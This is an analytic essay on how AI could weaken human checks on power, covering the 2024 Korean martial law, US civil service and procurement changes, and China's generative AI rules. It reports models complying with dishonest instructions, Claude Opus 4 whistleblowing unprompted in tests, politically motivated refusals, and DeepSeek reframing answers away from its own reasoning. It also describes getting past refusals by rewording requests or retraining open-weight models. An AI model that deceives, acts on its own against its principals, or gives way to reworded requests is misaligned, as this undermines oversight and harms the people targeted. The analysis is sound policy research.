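Finding the 14 people on the list would have been the easiest task to automate. Yeo had to ask another agency, and a man there declined to help. A system that combined phone locations with street cameras, and that the counterintelligence command could query directly, would have given him their locations within minutes. This technology existed in 2024. The arrests would still have required officers willing to detain the leaders of both main parties.

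Control of communications could have mattered even more. Lawmakers had more than two and a half hours to reach the Assembly, and their phones worked throughout. A few compliant operators could have cut off the whole network without AI, but that would have alarmed everyone and could have disrupted the government's own calls. Software that blocked selected accounts and messages would have been harder to notice. Keeping out another 40 lawmakers would have defeated the motion, because 190 were in the chamber and 151 votes were needed.

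Armed sentry robots or drones at the fence might have made up those 40 by keeping people back from the wall, if Yoon was willing to have them hurt lawmakers in front of television cameras. Clearing the chamber would have been much harder. Machines would have had to get past barricades in a crowded building, pick out the lawmakers from staff and journalists, and carry them out alive. No army had such a force in 2024. With one, Yoon might have kept martial law going even after the Assembly voted to end it. Prosecutors said he told a commander after the vote to carry on, because he could declare martial law a second or third time. The soldiers returned to their bases, but robots programmed to follow his orders despite the vote would have stayed.

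Automation would have helped Yoon less with what came next. He would still have needed civil servants to run the country and judges to accept his decrees, or replacements for both. He would also have had to deal with opposition in his own party, at least a dozen of whose members voted to impeach him. He could have arrested them, as Saied did with many of his opponents, but that would have taken months and involved far more people than one night at the Assembly.

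The helicopters are a less obvious case, because automation might have helped either side. Colonel Kim Moon-sang followed procedure and held them up because the request had no stated purpose. Software controlling the airspace under the same rule would also have refused. If its designers had given the president or defence minister an override, the special forces could have landed about 40 minutes earlier, while many lawmakers were still on their way.

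## The US civil service since 2025: replacing officials who can refuse

Yoon Suk Yeol needed soldiers for one night, but a leader who wants to escape legal limits for years also needs civilian officials to pay benefits, audit taxes, bring prosecutions and keep the records that courts later read. The United States has more than two million such officials. Since January 2025, its government has cut their number, made thousands of senior ones easier to dismiss and more than doubled the number of AI uses it lists. How much this weakens officials as a check on the president depends on how well their refusals constrained presidents before and how much of their work AI now does.

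### How officials check a leader

Officials usually resist orders without openly defying them. They choose which cases to pursue and how to read a vague instruction. They can delay an order by asking for it in writing, or send it to the agency's lawyers. If the lawyers say it is illegal, everyone else has a reason to stop. Officials can also resign, or take what they know to an inspector general, Congress or the press. According to *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), officials do these things because they have moral and political commitments of their own, the law protects employees who refuse to break it, and a later government might prosecute those who complied.

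In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, asked the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Johnnie Walters, to investigate several hundred staff and donors of Nixon's election opponent, and gave him a list of their names. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters did not order the audits. He locked the list in a safe and gave it to a congressional committee the following year.

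A more recent refusal had a mixed result. In February 2025 the Justice Department told Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. She and several other prosecutors resigned before a department lawyer signed the request to dismiss the charges. The resignations made the reasons for the request public but did not stop the dismissal. The judge dismissed the charges permanently, so the government could not pressure the mayor by threatening to revive them.

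Officials can use the same methods against lawful orders. James Jeffrey, the US envoy for Syria, said in November 2020 that his team had played "shell games" to hide from President Trump how many American troops were still there. Trump had wanted them out, and as commander-in-chief he was entitled to decide. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, Goldsmith points out that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein answers that people should ask how they would feel about the other party having the same power, and that the president, Congress and career officials may together reflect what voters want better than the president alone. Their disagreement is partly about democracy, and evidence about AI will not settle it. Any protection strong enough to shelter officials like Walters will also shelter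 some who do what Jeffrey did.

### Cuts, data access and at-will posts

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit associated with the businessman Elon Musk. Its staff went into agencies to cut jobs and contracts and gain access to databases. About 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, and 68,000 joined. The Partnership for Public Service estimates that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, as reported by the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026). Staff cuts remove people who might refuse orders, but they also leave fewer people to carry orders out. They increase a president's power over the public mainly if software takes over the work.

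DOGE's access to government data caused several disputes. David Lebryk, a senior career official at the Treasury, left in January 2025 after a disagreement over DOGE's access to the government's payment system. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. The Justice Department told a court in January 2026 that a DOGE staff member at the Social Security Administration had signed a "voter data agreement" with an advocacy group that hoped to overturn election results in some states. The agency had found no evidence that its records reached the group. Goldsmith sees DOGE as a model for going around an agency, because a White House team takes the agency's information to the White House and comes back with orders.

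The change in employment law came a year later. *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), a final rule from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), lets the government move career posts that influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies can dismiss people in these posts at will, without the usual procedures or appeals. OPM argues that job protection has allowed officials to resist policies that voters chose, and that a president needs to be able to remove those who deliberately subvert his directives. It adds that federal employees had no right to appeal a dismissal for the first six decades of the merit system, which began in 1883.

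Of the 40,500 comments OPM received on the proposal, 94% opposed it, though people who comment on federal rules are not a random sample. In *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce*, the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service accepts that agencies manage poor performance badly, but denies that a lack of presidential control is the cause.

On 3 June 2026, Trump applied the new category to nearly 8,000 positions, far fewer than the 50,000 OPM had expected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026). E&E News' *Trump rattles federal workforce with latest order* reports that a senior official told reporters the president could add more later. About 97% of the posts are at the highest career levels below the Senior Executive Service. The affected employees include directors, people who draft regulations and people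 who help decide who gets federal grants, according to Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*. Much of the resistance in Seoul came from people at roughly this level, one or two levels below the president's loyalists.

OPM points out that the rule bans loyalty tests and keeps whistleblower protections. However, the rule relies on each agency to set its own policies against improper dismissals, so an official who refused an unlawful order would depend on the agency that gave the order for protection. At-will status does not guarantee obedience, since Walters and Shultz refused Nixon even though both were political appointees he could have dismissed. But it does make refusing riskier, and that risk now extends to career staff who took their jobs expecting more security.

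### What 3,611 uses of AI amount to

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, published its latest inventory of government AI in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, 105% more than the 1,757 reported for 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the growth at 70%. That implies about 2,100 uses in 2024, so Sanders and Schneier presumably used a fuller version of that year's list.

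The total is a poor measure of how much AI does. Only 1,818 of the uses were in operation or on trial, as Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) reports, and agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning they can shape decisions with legal or material consequences for someone. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 215 of those, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55. An entry could be anything from an experiment in a single office to a chatbot for a whole department. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also allowed agencies to report ordinary commercial tools in bulk and exempted the Defense Department, so the inventory leaves out the part of the executive branch with the most force.

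Federal agencies commonly use AI to find and summarise text, recognise patterns, predict outcomes and answer questions through chatbots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Most of these uses assist an official who still makes the decision. An official who reads an AI summary of a benefits claim can refuse to reject the claim. If software scores the claims, the official can still overrule the score, but may seldom do so when many claims are waiting. If the software also issues the rejection, nobody can object before the claimant is harmed.

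Michigan tried replacing officials entirely, using much simpler technology. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, often without any human decision. The state later reviewed 22,427 of those automatic accusations and found that 93% were wrong. Nobody had ordered the agency to break the law, but the system carried out a bad instruction thousands of times, whereas a caseworker might have complained after the first dozen.

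The federal "high-impact" label does not distinguish between advice and decisions of this kind. Sanders and Schneier find that the inventory lists many plans to hand sensitive functions over to AI, but agencies may not carry them all out. O'Keefe and colleagues, who worry about the same future, wrote in May 2026 that the most advanced AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

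### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) gives the fullest account of how AI might replace officials who can refuse orders. Rozenshtein teaches law at the University of Minnesota and was once a national security lawyer at the Justice Department. His argument requires only the AI of 2025 or the few years after it, not the superhuman systems in Forethought's coup scenarios.

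Rozenshtein begins with emergency powers. In his scenario, a foreign state uses AI to attack the power grid, and within hours the president invokes several emergency laws, monitors network traffic and screens financial transactions. The crisis ends in two days, but the surveillance continues. Rozenshtein argues that emergencies used to be rare and temporary, whereas AI will let adversaries attack constantly. He notes that the United States already has more than 40 continuing national emergencies, which suggests that presidents can prolong them without AI. He is mostly right that courts usually defer, with a large recent exception. He had cited Trump's use of an emergency law to impose tariffs, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorise them.

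He uses "perfect enforcement" to describe what happens when the government has enough staff to pursue every violation. Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases. An AI system that identified everyone who had overstayed a visa and generated an order against each person would remove that leniency, and the president could say he was only carrying out the law. The courts might even prefer this, because a machine could treat identical cases the same way. But detecting violations takes far fewer resources than acting on them, and deportations still need officers, detention centres and judges. A leader who wants to keep power would also gain more from the selective enforcement that Davidson describes.

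Under information dominance, the president floods public debate with messages written for each reader. The US Constitution's protection of free speech does not restrict the government's own speech, and no court has limited its volume. In Rozenshtein's example, when a scandal breaks in 2027, a worried parent in Ohio sees claims that the investigation threatens police funding, while a law student next door reads about partisan witch hunts. This part of his argument is weaker because the president's opponents can write with AI too. The president's advantage would have to come from the social media companies, which Rozenshtein imagines burying unfavourable news at the White House's urging. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, but a company that wants government contracts may comply without being coerced.

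The law professor Ashley Deeks calls AI in national security a "double black box" because nobody can fully explain the AI and the government keeps the programmes that use it secret. Rozenshtein describes an American system that detects a foreign intrusion at 3:47 a.m. and disables military networks abroad three minutes later. Congress learns of it from the news. The president has no part in the decision and hears about it at breakfast, which counts against treating this as a case of presidential power. The influence that Congress and the courts lose goes to whoever wrote the system's standing instructions.

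The last mechanism is about control inside the government. Under the theory of the unitary executive, all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to direct everyone who exercises it. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees in 400 agencies, so the theory has had limited practical effect. Rozenshtein proposes that AI could give the president this control. Developers would train a model, which he calls TrumpGPT, on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to check memos and decisions against it, and the White House would regularly show the president a sample of its answers so that he could correct them. The model's answers would stand in for the president's opinion even on matters he had never considered, such as wetland permits and organic labels.

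Rozenshtein gives a real example, though an early and clumsy one. After the administration offered federal employees a chance to resign in January 2025, DOGE used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to sort the replies. It later asked employees to list what they had done each week, and used AI to assess whether their jobs were essential. The same method could be used to search every email for disloyalty. Because the model was open-weight, Meta could not have stopped this. Rozenshtein was less certain in his later conversation with Goldsmith, and said he did not know how far DOGE had got with the weekly emails.

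Goldsmith doubts that such a system would work well, partly because a president's preferences can be unstable. He cites a second strike on a suspected drug boat near Venezuela, which Trump afterwards said he would not have wanted. Officials also learn from arguing with each other, including facts the president never knew. Goldsmith is also very sceptical that the US government is competent enough to build the system within three to five years. Rozenshtein replies with a weaker claim, that the model only has to reflect the president's wishes better than the existing officials do. He adds that, for people who study executive power, even a 10% stronger executive is a very big change. He expects this change first in routine rulings, which are most of the executive branch's work by volume. A model that scored every asylum application could be set to approve nearly everyone or nearly no one.

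Of the five mechanisms, putting an AI model between the White House and every caseworker most directly affects officials' ability to refuse. It removes the points at which someone could say no, while the other four expand what the president can order.

### Information up, or orders down

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, agrees that AI could concentrate power in the presidency but thinks Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. He expects the larger change to come from sending information up to one model in the Oval Office. In his design, the president uses a central interface backed by AI agents, perhaps one for each major department, that draw on classified and unclassified data. He thinks a model like this is inevitable because chief executives and the president's subordinates already use AI to help them make decisions.

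Few rules would apply to a president's use of AI, because most limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. According to DiNapoli, the Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance of Americans, a records law would cover at least some of the prompts and answers, and Congress could make funding conditional on keeping full logs. The Constitution may also bar a president from handing certain decisions to AI, such as whether to sign a bill. He also warns that a model that flatters its user could become an echo chamber at the top of government.

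The two designs would help a usurper in different ways. DiNapoli's presidential model resembles the strategic adviser in Forethought's executive coup scenario. It could help a president decide which official to replace or which law to stretch, but people would still have to carry out the plan. Rozenshtein's model would reduce their resistance. A president with both models would also know more about the executive branch.

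O'Keefe and colleagues describe what would happen if AI agents did officials' jobs. Unlike Forethought, they expect developers to make the agents loyal to the president unless the law requires otherwise. Agents built to protect government secrets would not leak them, so leaders might give AI their most controversial work. The agents could act before a court could issue an injunction, and one that hacked a rival politician might be hard to trace to the government. The coauthors disagree about how much AI should do in public administration, and some want it to do a great deal, so their agenda is mostly open questions. They ask, for instance, whether Congress should approve each system before an agency uses it for a given function, and which kinds of bureaucratic friction protect liberty and which only waste time.

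### Whether AI could refuse in the official's place

If AI takes over an official's work, it might also take over the official's duty to refuse illegal orders. This is the idea behind law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and two co-authors proposed in a 2025 law review article. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, whoever gives the order, and they want the law to require this at least of agents that exercise government power. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users but indifferent to the law. The proposal would treat AI agents as having legal duties without giving them legal rights.

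Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that the idea makes sense but that nobody quite knows how to do it. Like Forethought's robot soldiers, a model that handles audits may lack the facts to judge whether an order is lawful. Someone also has to decide whose interpretation of the law the model should follow. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which Goldsmith once led, issues legal opinions that the executive branch treats as binding. A model that accepted those opinions would obey any order the office had approved. If it relied on its own interpretation instead, a private company's software could veto an elected government's decisions. A workable version would probably treat court rulings as final and ask for outside review before acting when no court had ruled.

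Developers have begun to write rules about this. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed. Claude should refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic gives the order. It should judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable to courts and elections, and whether the action is open or concealed. The absolute prohibition covers only extreme attempts to seize control of society, so an ordinary unlawful audit would be a matter for Claude's judgement. Anthropic also says that the constitution does not fully apply to some specialised models it trains.

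OpenAI's rules put more weight on instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how OpenAI's models should behave, within firm boundaries set by the company and subject to human oversight. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that intent. Versions from 2025 ruled out mass surveillance and using models to erode participation in civic life. But a single order from a government agency would seldom look like either, and it would come from someone who appears to have the right to give it.

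Walters not only refused but also kept the list and gave it to Congress. In tests Anthropic reported in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes did something similar, emailing regulators or journalists when it had found evidence of serious fraud, had access to email and had instructions to act boldly. Anthropic considered this risky because a model can misread partial evidence, and Claude's constitution rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. That rule is sensible for a system that deals with millions of strangers, but in a government office it could keep a refused order secret.

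### The government's terms

The US government is a large enough customer that it can also ask AI vendors for systems that refuse less. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, published a draft clause for AI purchases. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the systems from refusing "to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights.

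Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) predicted that this would affect filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires and that vendors apply while a model is running. Refusals built into the weights might have survived. So might refusals of plainly illegal requests, since the licence covered only lawful purposes. But a model that refused an order of doubtful legality would have been applying its developer's view of the law over the government's, and the developer would have had trouble showing that the refusal was more than a discretionary policy.

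GSA dropped much of this after objections from industry. In June it limited the licence to the purposes of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) mentions no ban on refusals among the clause's terms. The clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content", and requires vendors to report within seven days any change that materially weakens safety guardrails. It overrides a vendor's own policies where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

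Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will (*'Hallelujah'*, 2026) that the final text leaves less opportunity for political abuse, though an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". One sentence in a standard contract was enough to ask for obedient AI, and it could have removed many vendors' own limits across the civilian government. The pressure that removed the broad licence came largely from companies with commercial reasons to object. The armed forces have pursued "any lawful use" terms separately.

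### How people and models respond to dishonest instructions

The best-known experiments comparing people and models directly on this appear in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025 by Nils Köbis and colleagues. Participants reported the roll of a die and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves. Among those who let a machine report for them and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest, perhaps because they never had to tell the lie themselves.

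The researchers then gave written instructions to human agents and to language models. Both usually followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied roughly 40% of the time and GPT-4 more than 90%. In a second task, reporting income for tax, about a quarter of the people and about 60% of GPT-4's responses complied. Other models also complied more often than people. General reminders about ethics did little to change this. The most effective remedy was a specific ban on misreporting in the user's own instructions, but a dishonest user would be unlikely to include one.

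These results support O'Keefe and his co-authors' fear that AI obeys by default, but they probably overstate how often human officials would refuse. The participants took instructions from strangers who could not dismiss them, and small sums were at stake. Authority changes how people behave. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment, in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers gave what they believed was the strongest electric shock because a researcher told them to continue. The models that Köbis tested date from 2024 or earlier, and a developer could train a model to refuse dishonest tax reports. The gap between people and machines therefore reflects how companies had trained those models, and it could change if the training does.

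### One audit order, 100 clerks and one model

Suppose a president wants to punish 10,000 opposition donors with tax audits, and the IRS chief, unlike Walters, agrees. The order is illegal because in 1998 Congress made it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Congress also required IRS employees who receive such a request to report it to an inspector general.

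The chief divides the list among 100 clerks, who must open 100 audits each. Suppose, for illustration, that each clerk independently has a 5% chance of refusing and a 2% chance of reporting the order to someone outside the agency. About five clerks refuse, their supervisor gives their 500 files to colleagues, and all 10,000 audits still go ahead. But the chance that nobody reports the order is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so there is about an 87% chance that at least one clerk reports it.

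If one model opens the audits, perhaps three people know about the order. The table compares the chance of exposure under different arrangements.

| Who sees the order | Chance each person reports it | Chance someone does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clerks | 2% | 87% |
| 100 clerks who fear dismissal | 0.5% | 39% |
| 3 people who run the model | 2% | 6% |
| 3 people who run the model and 20 outside reviewers | 2% | 37% |

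Even without AI, fear of dismissal cuts the risk of exposure by more than half. Automation cuts it much further, even if the remaining staff are as brave as the clerks were. Sending a sample of cases to 20 outside reviewers would restore some of that risk, but only if they could see how the agency had chosen the taxpayers.

The model might refuse. If it did so reliably, it would protect the donors better than human clerks would, since one refusal would stop all 10,000 audits. A model that refuses such requests 99% of the time has a 95% chance of refusing five differently worded ones in a row. If it refuses 60% of the time, that chance falls to 8%. The chief can try different wordings in private until one works, usually without the risk of exposure that comes with asking a human clerk. He can also request audits of everyone with certain deductions that the donors happen to share, or switch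 to an open-weight model and train the refusals out of it.

Developers could close much of this gap by building the 1998 reporting duty into the system, so that it automatically told an inspector general about any request to target named people. The chance of exposure could then exceed the clerks' 87%. But whoever receives the reports would need some independence from the president, and Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general within days of returning to office in 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest studying whether government AI could report instead to Congress, whose members a president cannot fire.

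## China's generative AI rules: safety checks and political control together

China's government sets rules for every generative AI service offered to the public on the mainland, whereas the US General Services Administration's contract clause affects only the models that federal agencies buy. The tests China requires cover political speech as well as pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The Chinese Communist Party faces no competitive elections and controls the courts, so it has little need to grab power. But its AI safety rules may help it stay in power, and some of the same rules could help a leader in another country grab power.

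### What a company must do before launch

China's main rules on generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven central government agencies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They apply only to services for the public, so a company can develop a model or use one internally without following them. For the same reason, they don't cover a police force that uses a model in its own work.

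Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The same clause bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, as well as obscenity, false information and the promotion of terrorism. Other clauses require respect for privacy and intellectual property, and measures against discrimination.

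Providers generally need people's consent to use their personal information in training data, and must try to keep children from becoming addicted to their services. When they find users breaking the law, they must keep records, report to the authorities and take steps such as limiting or suspending the service. Inspectors can require providers to explain their training data and algorithms.

A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which covers nearly any public chatbot, also needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. The company assesses its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its blocked keywords, test questions and instructions for the people who label training data. Officials then test the model themselves. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026)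 describes the procedure as government approval before release.

CAC figures show that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The CAC can take down services that have not filed, and app stores must check an app's compliance before listing it, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

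### Testing a chatbot against the standard

The technical requirements are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The group on socialist values has eight:

- inciting subversion of the state or the socialist system
- endangering national security, interests or image
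- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit

The remaining groups contain nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of personal rights such as privacy and reputation, and two kinds of unreliable answer that matter in fields like medicine.

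A company must first reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It also builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each socialist-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and updates the list every week. It then gives the model three tests.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
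| Safe answers, covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% pass mark and the 5% limit on data sources are in the standard's main text. The keyword counts, question banks and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", so they are formally guidance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

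Suppose a company tests a chatbot that handles everything well except the first three risks on the list above. For example, it gives arguments against one-party rule when a user asks for them. The company's question banks are the smallest the standard allows, with the minimum number of questions on each of those three risks. The three risks then account for 150 of the 2,000 safe-answer questions and 60 of the 500 questions the model should refuse. In samples with the same proportions, the chatbot gives 75 bad answers out of 1,000 and passes the safe-answer test with 92.5%. But it also answers 36 of the 300 questions it should refuse, so it fails the refusal test with 88%.

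The standard sets no separate pass marks for political speech and ordinary harms, so a chatbot that obeyed every political limit but failed on terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography would get the same scores as one with the opposite results.

If the company responded by training the chatbot to avoid Chinese politics altogether, the chatbot could fail again, because the questions it should answer include at least 20 on China's system and 20 on its image. If it refused all of those, it would refuse about 24 of the 300 questions in the sample, or 8%. To pass all three tests, it has to discuss China's political system in terms that the safe-answer test accepts.

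### Rules added since 2025

Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded identifiers (Xinhua, *China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026). Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added general commitments to support AI research and improve ethics rules and risk monitoring. In March 2026, regulators told organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Some work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an expert review.

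A larger addition covers chatbots that simulate a human personality and hold continuing emotional conversations. Those rules came into force on 15 July 2026 and aim to protect national security as well as individuals' rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that these services may not give minors content that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotions. The draft rules, too, grouped political harms with ordinary ones, listing threats to national security and illegal religious activities alongside obscenity and gambling, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026).

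China still has no comprehensive national AI law. In November 2026 the government said it would speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

### Refusals, errors and omissions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

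Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in this part of the study. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were similar to the American models, at about 8%.

Chinese models might differ because of their training data or market rather than regulation. The evidence against this is that the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, and that switching a model from Chinese to English changed its refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one whose tested version predated the Interim Measures. Pan and Xu caution that its academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate, and that their study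 cannot establish that regulation caused the refusals.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of politics lead AI models to refuse requests. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, grouped into matched sets. The requests in each set differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in a Chinese one.

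The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, against 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the request was to mobilise people in support of the government, they refused 54% of the time. Research on Chinese social media in the early 2010s similarly found that censors left a lot of harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together. The models are less selective than those censors, and refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

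American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests and found no statistically significant difference between the two countries' models. The experiment that varied only the setting is better evidence of political control, though it cannot show whether regulation, training data or a company's caution caused the result.

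Refusal rates also don't capture all of the political control. The models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, for example by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright blocks but substantial evidence that the model dropped or reframed sensitive material between its reasoning and its final answer. A standard that penalises unnecessary refusals gives companies a reason to prefer answers that deflect, omit or reframe.

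Some of this influence reaches models that Beijing does not regulate. Waight and colleagues (2026) attribute it to state-coordinated media in training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Users abroad could also encounter the refusals built into Chinese open-weight models.

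### Unrest, facial recognition and innovation

The best-known evidence that AI helps the party stay in power concerns facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

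The economists then tested whether the purchases worked by looking at weather that makes protests more likely. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. The contractors also benefited. In the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract, they produced about 49% more software than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Repression and innovation could therefore reinforce each other.

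The test of whether surveillance works is indirect. A local government that buys cameras may also hire more police, and the data on unrest come from news reports, which censors can suppress. The finding that unrest leads local governments to buy surveillance technology is more reliable.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by Beraja and his co-authors, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their institutions also tended to weaken around the same time. AI exports from the United States did not skew towards autocracies. The correlation does not show that Chinese imports weakened institutions, because a government that is already dismantling checks on its power has more use for surveillance.

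The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends on police, party organisations and a huge network of informants, and that cameras and software supplement their work. If he is right, even the government that has invested most heavily in these tools still needs the human cooperation that Forethought fears AI will make unnecessary.

### Whether the rules entrench the party

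The generative AI rules deal with ordinary harms too. Xinhua reports that by September 2026, a national campaign against AI misuse had removed over 5.61 million pieces of content and penalised more than 49,000 accounts. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms children, and the published examples include accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to pose as public figures. Chambers reports that the founder of a companion service, Alien Chat, is being prosecuted over AI-generated pornography. Only three of the standard's 31 risks are plainly political, although officials could interpret "false and harmful information" very broadly.

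The campaign figures do not separate political material from the rest. Pan and Xu quote the CAC as saying that companies in a similar 2025 campaign improved their accuracy at "blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content". The regulator evidently treats blocking both as the same kind of work.

Companies also won concessions. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required generated content to be true and accurate, and given providers three months to retrain a model to stop it repeating banned output. The final version requires only effective measures to increase accuracy, drops the deadline and exempts models that are not for the public. The final rules on human-like chatbots exclude customer service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' trade briefing *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu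 and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the testing standard. These concessions reduced companies' costs and legal risks, but the final Interim Measures kept the draft's ban on subversive content.

A third reply is that the party controlled speech long before AI. This is true, so chatbot rules cannot explain the party's hold on power, but they do extend censorship to private work. A social media platform removes what people have published, whereas a model can refuse to help them write it. Liu and colleagues point out that only the user sees the refusal. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).

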